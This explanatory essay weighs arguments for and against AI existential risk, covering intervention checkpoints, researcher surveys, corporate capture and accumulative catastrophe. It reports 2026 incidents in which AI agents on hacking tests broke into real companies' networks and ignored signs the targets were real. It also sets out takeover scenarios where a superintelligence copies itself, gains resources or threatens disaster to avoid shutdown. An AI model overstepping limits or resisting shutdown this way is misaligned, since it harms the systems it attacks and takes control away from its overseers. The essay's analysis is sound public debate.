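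Newport blames the attack on Hugging Face on the people at OpenAI, since millions of software developers use AI agents with few problems. OpenAI had added dangerous features to such agents, removed restrictions and run many of them with poor containment, because it badly wanted a good result on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the highway in the hope that one of them will win a navigation contest before it crashes. He allows that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have played a part, but he mostly blames its belief that humanity's fate depends on winning the race to superintelligence. He expects such companies to cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

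Human carelessness and the models' own behavior can both explain the same event. Anthropic connected the test to the internet by mistake, and its models then ignored signs that they were attacking someone real. Better isolation could prevent such mistakes in tests, but an agent that works for a customer has to be connected to real systems, where a tendency to overstep limits matters a great deal.

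The break-ins were still very different from the paperclip story. The models were carrying out a hacking task people had given them, and none of the accounts describes a model seeking power for its own purposes. The break-ins are evidence for the most ordinary part of the case for worrying about unfriendly AI, that a system may pursue an assigned goal past limits its makers took for granted. They provide little evidence about whether a more capable system would try to take control of the world.

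Even the people raising the alarm see little threat from today's models. Evan Hubinger, who is worried about the next decade, said that "the risk from present models is low", as Common Dreams reported. He and Newport therefore disagree mainly about models that don't exist yet.

Newport's explanation also makes it harder to argue that the problem can wait. If companies test their models carelessly even though their own staff think AI could kill everyone, it would be unwise to rely on them to stop in time once the models are more dangerous. Newport wants outsiders to intervene, even though he thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale.

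### Could people stop it on the way?

A person can accept that superintelligence is possible and still think there will be plenty of time to prevent a disaster. For example, the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, says that one can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer, and that the way to deal with it is straightforward: "don't build one."

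Blake Richards and three other AI researchers made a longer case in their 2023 Noema essay. They point out that a species' ability to wipe out another has not depended on greater intelligence. Plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, by changing the atmosphere, and many of the animals that died were surely more intelligent than plants. When one species does destroy another, it competes for the same resources, hunts the other species, or ruins its environment. AI does not compete with us for resources, because we supply its electricity and chips. It would need us as much as we need the plants that produce our oxygen. An AI could survive getting rid of people only if machines ran every mine, power station, cargo ship and chip factory.

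Swoboda and colleagues turn this line of thought into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, events would have to pass several checkpoints:

1. People decide whether to build it.
2. People decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
3. The economy becomes fully automated.
4. People decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
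5. People can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

At each checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene. The argument concludes that they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

People can have several chances to prevent a danger and still miss them all. Pinker's argument also gives no reason to ignore the danger in the meantime, because someone has to recognize each checkpoint and be ready to act there. Supporters of a pause in AI development use the same reasoning as Pinker but think the time to stop building is now.

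Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint comes before any superintelligence exists, when people decide whether to build one. This checkpoint works only if people can tell that they are about to build something dangerous and can agree not to. The paper gives reasons to doubt both. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for explaining what happens inside a model can give plausible but false explanations. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading AI company joined.

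By 2026 the companies recognized the danger more openly, but this did not stop the race. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers increasingly believe that they cannot safely slow down alone, and want governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the break-ins. But on August 28 OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

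Human control of resources might not restrain a superintelligence, though it looks like a safer checkpoint. People own the chips and power stations today and can refuse to build more, but a superintelligence might not have to ask for them. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that it could make money on financial markets, influence public opinion with persuasive fakes, or exploit unknown flaws in software. Even if it did depend on people, that would protect us only until it had a substitute, and it would have a reason to look for one. It could also need people without letting them decide anything, as farmers need their cattle.

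The need to fully automate the economy first is the strongest obstacle to extinction on the list, because automation would take a long time and everyone could see it happening. Noema notes that robotics has advanced much more slowly than software. But each step toward automation would probably be an ordinary purchase that saved some company money, and no single purchase would look like the last chance to stop. A superintelligence might also design better robots much faster than people do. And the kind of takeover Paul Christiano fears, in which people survive but lose all power, would not require full automation.

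Governments can keep AI away from nuclear and biological weapons while it is still weak. According to Noema, nearly everyone could agree to leave autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command, and this would be worth doing even if superintelligence never came. But a rule about what people may give an AI does not restrain an AI that can take things without permission. The break-ins of 2026 were a small example, since nobody had given those models access to the companies they entered. Nuclear command systems should be far better defended than a company's network, but an AI attacking them would also be far more capable than those models.

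In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI that was killing everyone and turn off the computers. This is reasonable for current models. But a superintelligence might have copied itself to many places beforehand, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would itself cause a disaster. It could also threaten to cause a disaster if anyone tried. By 2023 Schmidt was warning of existential risk himself, though mostly from malicious people.

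These replies by Swoboda and colleagues depend heavily on how they define superintelligence. If a machine greatly exceeds humans at planning, persuasion and nearly everything else, it will out-plan anyone trying to switch it off. Mueller's complaint about omnipotence has some force here, because the first system to outperform every scientist might still run in a few known data centers and be bad at dealing with police officers, so cutting the power could work. The later checkpoints offer some protection against a machine like that, but very little against one that is better than us at everything. Since nobody knows which we would face, counting on stopping an AI after it exists is risky. That leaves the decision whether to build one, which people would have to make while the threat was still speculative.

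The checkpoints in the Noema essay are also meant as warning signs, and most of them are physical, such as automated factories and autonomous weapons. None covers AI taking over AI research, which requires no mining or weapons and happens inside companies, where outsiders can't easily observe it. The July letter called for the ability to slow this development.

### What AI researchers believe

Richards and his co-authors compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end civilization but gets relatively little funding because it is improbable. Astronomers can estimate the odds of a strike from craters and orbits. AI has no such record, so both sides appeal to expert opinion.

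The Noema article argued that anyone who really found extinction by AI plausible should want to stop all AI research or have governments control it as tightly as nuclear weapons research. It said that most researchers probably wanted neither, and concluded that they must think the danger remote. Opinion now looks different. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is milder than a ban on all research, and some may want a slowdown for reasons other than extinction, but it suggests that many researchers see some cause for concern.

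People still cite a 2023 survey for the probability of extinction. It was led by Katja Grace, who also wrote the counterarguments to the case for AI risk, and it put several versions of the question to a sample of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one version, which asked how likely AI progress was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher figures. The question also combines extinction with a loss of power that people might survive, so the median for extinction alone could be lower.

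The wording of such questions affects the answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. According to Nolan, the typical answer in a 2022 survey was also 5 percent, but it rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Describing a way for the disaster to happen can make it seem more likely, even though the question then covers fewer possibilities.

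Who answers matters even more. The organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put an adapted version of the 2023 question to their audience. The average answer before the event began was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean. The organizers think this is probably because people who were already worried chose to come. AI companies may attract worried people too. Klainerman mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Christiano, quoted in Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), spoke more cautiously of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Marks says that more senior employees at AI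 developers are more concerned. They may know something that other researchers don't, or they may have joined these companies because they already thought AI would become extremely powerful.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" RAI UK's summary of the survey is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may well name disinformation as the biggest worry, because it is already happening, and still think that 5 percent is far too high.

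## Are people and companies the real danger?

Someone who wants to deceive people can use an AI model to produce disinformation, even if the model isn't superintelligent. Some critics think the gravest dangers of AI are like this too. They expect people, companies or governments to do terrible things with AI before any machine does them on its own, so they don't have to prove that superintelligence is impossible or far away.

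### The rogue human

A statement in May 2023 called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI organization fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan responded in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do it, and much earlier. Their "rogue humans" include people who use AI negligently or recklessly as well as those who mean harm.

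It is hard to dispute that people misusing AI are a more immediate danger than a rogue AI. To kill people with a new virus, a rogue AI would need the skill to design one, a goal that the virus served and some way to get it made. A terrorist group already has the goal and people to do the laboratory work. It mainly lacks the skill, which AI may supply. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to discover medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known.

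The claim that people and companies are the more likely danger is easier to dispute when the harm is extinction. Plenty of people want to steal money, crush a protest or destroy an enemy, but very few want to kill everyone, including themselves and their children. A misaligned AI could cause extinction without anyone wanting it.

Lazar and colleagues also doubted that the danger from rogue AI was urgent. They thought most people who signed the statement expected a runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They said that if the company leaders who signed feared that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. This was a fair challenge in 2023, but some forecasts have since moved much closer, and Christiano's "coin flip" covers only the next three years. Anyone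 who accepts that estimate can't assume there will be time to deal with rogue humans before rogue machines.

Their practical advice has held up better. They asked why anyone should trust us to handle future AI if we won't do the hard work of handling today's, and they wanted institutions that could do both. They also asked whether a democratic majority supports building superintelligent AI at all, which matters just as much to people who fear the machines themselves.

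### The Argument from Human Frailty

Other critics go further and conclude that superintelligence hardly needs separate study. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. "Frailty" covers ignorance, bias and forgetfulness, vices such as selfishness and recklessness, and the failings of whole organizations. It can do damage when engineers design a system, when people use it and when governments regulate it. The argument goes as follows:

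1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce existential risk from AI in this way.
4. People have other good reasons to reduce these frailties.
5. If people can reduce the risk in this way and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

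The conclusion is that there is little need to devote resources to unfriendly AI. We do have other reasons to reduce human frailty, since careless engineers and self-interested regulators do damage in every industry, but the rest of the argument is weaker.

Even if AI is dangerous only because of human frailty, people may not be able to reduce that frailty enough. Fires need oxygen, but nobody protects a forest by removing the air. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the leading experts Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. Their disagreement gives little reason to expect people to overcome their limitations in time, especially if they would get only one attempt with a superintelligence.

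The premise that human frailty always plays a part is either false or too broad to be useful. Several groups of researchers could each do careful work without knowing about the others, and their results could prove dangerous in combination even though nobody behaved badly. A defender of the argument can answer that failing to coordinate is a frailty, and so is leaving research to AI without enough supervision. But if all such cases count, then every harm from technology comes from human frailty. The break-ins of 2026 fit the premise, but engineers who want to prevent the next one have to study the models as well as the people who tested them.

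The last premise fails for a similar reason. Someone has to study how an AI takeover might happen to find out which human failings matter most. The argument also gives no reason why people can't work on both problems. Swoboda and colleagues accept the weaker point that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people dealt with familiar human limitations.

### Corporations as unfriendly AI

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang blames institutions rather than individuals in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a December 2017 BuzzFeed essay. He starts with Elon Musk's version of the paperclip maximizer, an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang suspects that technologists take it seriously because they are used to tech companies, which also pursue one goal, try to grow exponentially and hope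 to destroy their competitors.

Chiang used to find it odd that a machine clever enough to solve any problem would never question whether its plan was a good idea. Then he noticed that corporations don't either. The people in charge can, but the market does not reward them for it. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang finds it ironic that technologists hope to make superintelligence "friendly" when society did nothing to align Facebook's and Amazon's goals with the public good.

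Chiang also writes that if Mark Zuckerberg were giving the loudest warnings about AI, "a monster on the horizon" would make an effective "red herring". But Zuckerberg was complacent about AI, and Chiang thinks the people who do give warnings are probably sincere. In his view, they have imagined a machine that behaves as they do.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted Chiang's comparison but not his conclusion. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he wrote, but this does not prove that nobody will ever build one. He also disputed Chiang's history of the worry, noting that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed it and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's billionaires did. He argued that a fear can be correct even if it looks like projection, and complained of amateur therapists who explain away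 a patient's fears about her husband as projection and are then shocked to learn that he is abusing the children.

If anything, the comparison strengthens the case for worrying about AI. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, as Alexander notes, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Loosemore found it hard to believe that a capable system could understand what people want and do something else, but corporations already do this. One of Alexander's readers added that companies driven mainly by money are the most likely to build a superintelligence. If so, making them behave better would reduce both dangers.

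A corporation has weaknesses that make it easier to control, and a superintelligence might have none of them. A corporation consists of people who can quit, leak documents or go to prison, and it cannot think much faster than they do. Governments have also broken up companies that grew too powerful.

To show that unfriendly AI is not a real threat, Chiang needed an argument about AI itself. He later made one in the New Yorker that does not depend on the example of Uber. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argued that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions.

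### Who gives the orders?

The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a more careful case in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024). He supposes that AGI arrives in 2040 and no AI acts on its own before then. In 2039 AI would already be extremely capable, and its owner, which Acemoglu calls Corporation X, would be in control. If Corporation X wanted to destroy democracy and enslave people, it could do so a year before anyone had reason to fear AI acting on its own. Safeguards against malicious use would not help, because the company could still use its own technology however it liked.

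Even without bad intentions, Corporation X might enrich its shareholders until inequality undermined democracy, much as Acemoglu thinks social media has unintentionally harmed it. Competition from Corporation Y might only make both companies more ruthless. Acemoglu concludes that even if researchers succeed completely at alignment, people will not be safe without much stronger institutions to restrain tech companies and keep governments accountable.

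This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that alignment will be enough, because an aligned AI does what somebody wants, and it matters a great deal who that is. But Acemoglu's timetable makes the argument look stronger than it is. If AI starts acting on its own before AGI arrives, he moves his date up to that day, so humans are by definition still in control the year before. In reality, AI has become autonomous gradually. Agents already carry out long tasks alone, and some have overstepped their limits while still far from superintelligent. There may never be a year when AI is powerful enough to overthrow a democracy and still entirely obedient to its owner.

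Acemoglu ended by asking for more attention to immediate risks. But harm today does not rule out worse harm later, as Alexander argued in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a response to an earlier article by Acemoglu.

In 2024 Acemoglu thought it highly unlikely that AI was on a path to AGI. He now rates its abilities higher but still wants much the same reforms. In an interview for Lichtenberg's *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026), he said you would need to have "your head in the sand" to still think that AI merely produces plausible-sounding text, and he praised its mathematical proofs. He wants governments to limit the dominance of big tech, reconsider how they tax wages and capital gains, and support AI that makes workers more effective. He does not think liberal democracy could survive if 50 to 70 percent of people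 lost their jobs and their dignity at work. The case against Corporation X therefore grows stronger as AI improves, at least until the company loses control of it.

### A friendly master

Sparrow argues that people would lose their freedom even under a friendly superintelligence that no company controls. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. By this standard, people are unfree under a benevolent dictator, and they would also be unfree under a superintelligence that treated them well, because only its own wishes would keep it from harming them.

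A defender of Friendly AI might answer that the AI could ask people what they want and do only that, and that elected governments interfere in our lives without making us slaves. Sparrow replies that we can contest what a government does and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He doubts that engineers could build one that is incapable of wanting to act against us. Fixing its motives forever would also be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might differ from ours, as in the paperclip story.

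Sparrow calls worrying about how to make AI friendly "a distraction". He means that if research might really produce a superintelligence, we should reconsider doing it at all, not that we should forget about superintelligence and attend to present harms. He notes that some funding for Friendly AI work comes from people and companies that already hold great power over others, and asks whether that power is also incompatible with freedom.

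Sparrow's argument is strongest against giving complete control to a machine that nobody can stop, and weaker where people can still switch the machine off. Friendliness also still matters a great deal if someone is going to build a superintelligence whatever philosophers advise, because being its pet is better than being killed by it. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pets.

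### Criticism from inside the field

Some people who took superintelligence seriously also thought their own field focused too much on a single rogue machine. In the April 2012 post *against “AI risk”*, LessWrong contributor Wei Dai asked why the Singularity Institute and its supporters said so much less about biological disasters, highly destructive wars, bad philosophies that might spread and override our values, or digital copies of human minds multiplying until each had barely enough to live on. Dai thought it was strange to assume before doing any analysis that the dangers must come from AI, and that concentrating on one doomsday scenario made the group look like a cult.

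A reader who had studied several of these dangers replied that many of them were already AI risks, because a digital copy of a brain is also an AI. The reader thought biological threats were less likely to end humanity and noted that governments and Bill Gates were already paying attention to them.

Dai then objected to the word "risk", even for unfriendly AI, in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*. The word suggests a small chance of a sudden disaster, so a researcher can feel innocent as long as his own program is unlikely to destroy the Earth. Dai was just as worried about "slow steady progress towards losing the future". On this view, any advance that brings superintelligence closer without helping us to give it our values does harm, even if the advance itself is safe. The people responsible would include well-meaning scientists who publish harmless-looking results, as well as terrorists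 and greedy companies.

*Utopia in the fog*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called for more work on AI problems other than value alignment. It said the idea of a single superintelligence had become popular partly because it was simple and striking, and people repeated it because others did. Bostrom's book on superintelligence had 319 reviews on Amazon, while Robin Hanson's book about an economy of copied minds had 30. The post also argued that research tends to get harder as it advances, which might stop any one AI from pulling far ahead of the rest.

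The future might then contain many powerful agents, and it could go badly even if none of them took over. Competition might favor whatever reproduces fastest over anything we value. Countries might arm against each other because each could count the others' weapons but not verify their intentions. The post recommends research on game theory and on institutions that could keep such a world stable.

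One reader answered that a world of many superintelligent systems was already the default expectation, and that competition between them made alignment more urgent because nobody could take their time without falling behind. The author maintained that studying how many systems interact is different from studying one all-powerful system. Both were right. Alignment is necessary in a world of many AIs, but even perfectly obedient AIs on opposing sides can end up in a conflict that neither side wanted, just as armies can.

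### Even a tyrant needs alignment

Anyone who fears a dictator with a superintelligence assumes that the superintelligence will do what the dictator says. For that to happen, someone must already have solved alignment, at least well enough for the dictator's purposes.

One reader of Dai's second post suggested that engineering tools with no will of their own could make their users at least as powerful as a rogue AI. The reply was to think of the tool and its user as a single system. If the user's intelligence limits the system, it will be weaker than the same tool in the hands of a superhuman intelligence. Otherwise, the tool is making the decisions, and somebody has to make it follow the user's will.

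Corporation X would face this choice. If its managers checked every step of a plan to take over the country, they would limit their AI to human speed and understanding. If they left the plan to the AI, they would be in the same position as the owner of the paperclip factory.

People who worry about unfriendly AI can also question whether misuse on the largest scale would come first. An AI that could help a small group kill everyone, despite the efforts of everyone else and their AIs, would probably be capable enough that its makers would also have to worry about controlling it. This argument is convincing for a takeover of the world but less so for a plague, because a program could be brilliant at designing viruses and unable to plan anything else. Killing everyone with a virus would still be very hard, but a plague that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, and it might not require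 an AI that anyone could lose control of.

Which danger is greater depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is easy, tyrants can have machines that obey them, and the critics are right to look at people first. If it is very hard, even good people could not control their machines, so replacing the tyrants would not save us. Progress on alignment would also make AI more useful to tyrants, because it would follow their orders more reliably. Acemoglu's demand for stronger institutions therefore becomes more pressing as alignment improves.

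### Catastrophe without a culprit

AI technology could lead to human extinction without any one person or system causing it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post for AI researchers, includes several stories in which this happens.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University gives a more general account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is that one abrupt, large-scale event causes an existential catastrophe, as in the paperclip story. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that each leave society less able to cope with the next, until something triggers a collapse from which society cannot recover. Climate change is similar, since each emission seems minor but together they may do irreversible damage.

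Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch everyone, and people censor themselves. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks.

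None of this is enough to end civilization. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In the paperclip story, one superintelligence causes the disaster, reaching into every part of society and becoming harder to stop as it gains resources. In Kasirzadeh's story, many ordinary AI systems each affect only some parts of society, and the harm comes from how their effects combine. Rogue humans and selfish companies could cause every one of those disruptions, and every AI involved could be doing what its owner wanted.

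An obvious objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. But the pandemic shows only that damage can spread fast. Most economies recovered, and the argument depends on a permanent collapse.

In 2012, readers of Dai's first post disagreed about whether survivors would rebuild. One thought they probably would, because metals are easier to get from ruined cities than from the ground, and plants or rivers could supply energy. Another doubted it, because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal and oil.

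Kasirzadeh gives no probability for an accumulative catastrophe, but writes that there is no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a decisive one. That does not make it likely, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test how such disruptions would interact. Another objection is that the process is too complicated to predict. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as an advantage because it directs attention to early warning signs missing from a simple story about paperclips.

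Even if the collapse in the story would not be permanent, the distinction undermines the division between existential risks and other harms, which both camps often take for granted. In 2023 Hinton told CNN that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on extinction, and that hers were not "existentially serious". If harms can accumulate as Kasirzadeh describes, some of the harms that concern Gebru might be existentially serious. They could also make a decisive catastrophe more likely, because a society that can no longer agree on basic facts would find it much harder to decide not to build a superintelligence.

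Kasirzadeh recommends different kinds of oversight for the two risks. For a decisive catastrophe, governments would monitor advanced AI development centrally, much as they try to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. For an accumulative one, a network of regulators would each watch one part of society and share what they found, as financial regulators do to detect threats to the whole banking system. An agency that inspected only the most advanced models could miss the slow decline in the 2040 story, while regulators of banks and power grids could easily miss an AI company losing control of its own research.

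## Do warnings of extinction serve the companies that make AI?

Early in 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on how AI could endanger civilization. Seventeen days later, the company raised $30 billion from investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the essay "a pitch deck too".

A company might profit from warnings about its own product in three ways. The warnings can advertise the product's power to investors and customers, help win regulations that established companies can afford and newcomers can't, and shift the blame for harm from the company to the machine. Critics often don't distinguish between these benefits, but a warning that helps with regulators could easily scare off investors.

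### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that a technology will overturn the world accepts its makers' claims about its power and passes them on to a new audience. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026) names the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as perhaps the most vocal people to make this charge against extinction warnings. They regard AI as elaborate autocomplete, so they think anyone who fears it could kill everyone wildly overrates it.

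The socialist writer Richard Seymour develops the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). On X he had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a PR game, but in the article he does not doubt that people like Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say. He thinks they mistake a figure of speech for a fact. A language model, he argues, is a fixed mathematical function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers say it has a "goal" because this is a handy way to predict its behavior, but people who warn of extinction then treat the goal as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

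This part of Seymour's argument is weak. A chess program has no desires, yet when its opponent blocks one way of winning, it finds another. If a system reliably gets around obstacles to some outcome, it can be dangerous whether or not it has an inner life.

Seymour is more convincing on why the fear suits the companies. If AI could kill everyone, the danger becomes a reason for conscientious people to build it before unscrupulous people do. He notes that fears of this kind helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. The fear can serve the companies even if everyone who voices it is sincere. People who think AI is harmless have little reason to found a company devoted to AI safety, and people who think nobody should build it don't stay at one. Those who remain will tend to believe both that AI is extremely dangerous and that they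 are the right people to build it.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes the appeal to investors: companies that have yet to show a steady path to profit need some explanation for their enormous valuations, and ordinary business measures may seem irrelevant to "humanity's last invention". He also finds it convenient that forecasts have so often put AGI five to 20 years away, which is near enough to justify investing now and far enough off to postpone any reckoning. That was a fair complaint about the older forecasts, but it applies less to Paul Christiano's warning about the next three years, which everyone will soon be able to check.

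Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, extends the argument to customers. If AI can wipe out civilization, he jokes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". But his own research suggests that the companies do not rely on this appeal in their advertising. He studied more than 70 commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials offer help with tasks such as organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter.

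The 17-day gap between Amodei's essay and the $30 billion deal is not strong evidence either. Investors usually take longer than that to negotiate a deal of this size, and a company that warns of disaster year-round will have issued a warning shortly before any deal. Rapid growth could also explain the investors' interest. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the leading AI companies as the fastest-growing in human history.

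### Rules that suit the leaders

AI researcher Timnit Gebru thinks the real purpose of extinction talk is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and superintelligent, then lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws".

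How a company describes its product can matter legally. A rejected applicant can sue over a faulty hiring program under decades-old anti-discrimination laws. But if companies describe AI as a new kind of superior mind, lawmakers may decide that they need new rules, and will probably ask the companies to help write them. Two days before the interview, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a set of safety standards at the White House. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) lists Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those present. The standards were voluntary, as one would expect if Gebru is right.

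Critics on the right also say that warnings of extinction serve AI companies. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who later backed Trump, argued that some AI executives wanted regulation because it would create a government-approved cartel and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

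Gebru worries that the companies will escape the law, while Andreessen worries that they will bring about too much regulation. A single statute could do both by requiring an expensive license and protecting license holders from lawsuits. The AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October 2026, required no license but would have overridden some state laws, so it fits Gebru's complaint better than Andreessen's.

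The best way to recognize capture is to ask whom a rule would burden. Requiring a license for every developer would hurt start-ups most, while a rule for only the largest models would burden the market leaders and leave most start-ups alone. O'Sullivan criticizes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, because it reserved its most forceful obligations for developers of the largest models. He takes this as a sign that governments care too much about hypothetical dangers. But if market leaders were using fear to burden their smaller rivals, this was an odd result for them to want.

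It is harder to judge whether a slowdown would serve the leading companies. Their rivals would catch up if only the leaders had to slow down, but if everyone had to stop where they are, the leaders would keep their lead for as long as the rule lasted, which they might find very attractive.

### Blaming the machine

When an AI model breaks into a company's network, people can say either that the model escaped or that its developer failed to contain it. The first description makes the developer sound like a bystander. In a September 2026 opinion piece for Truthout, Talia Ringer warned against letting AI companies "launder responsibility for tools they created".

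O'Sullivan thinks that talk of superintelligence turns questions about corporate accountability into abstract puzzles about consciousness and control. In his view, debate about whether a future machine might kill us draws attention away from the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates today, and it lets executives present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. He adds that a company's safety team can provide moral cover for rapid development, since ordinary regulation looks trivial next to research on preventing extinction.

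Lennard (2026) writes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever executives believe, extinction talk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI. She finds it suspicious that Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as people of different political views were uniting against data centers and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

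A 2023 editorial in Nature took a similar position, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" but that serious discussion of actual risks is.

But warning people about its own products is a strange way for a company to avoid blame. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He means to show how absurd the AI companies sound. But admitting the fire risk would help anyone who later sued Ford over a burned truck, because it would prove that Ford had known about the danger. An AI company that admits it cannot reliably control its models will likewise struggle to call an accident unforeseeable.

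The second half of Ford's announcement is a better excuse, because a company can point to less cautious rivals and present its decision as forced by competition. O'Sullivan writes that when technology leaders tell us nobody can stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us."

Even so, the break-ins of 2026 did not deflect attention from the companies for long. Cal Newport blamed the people at OpenAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who takes the danger from AI seriously, responded with plans for a bill that would ban companies from building superintelligence.

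### What Jacob Coxon gave up

The events of September 2026 are a good test of whether extinction warnings serve AI companies, because the year's most famous warning came from inside a company that was about to sell shares to the public.

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. On September 8 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Nolan, he said that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."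 He said many executives are more frightened in private than they sound in the press, where they choose their words to seem sensible.

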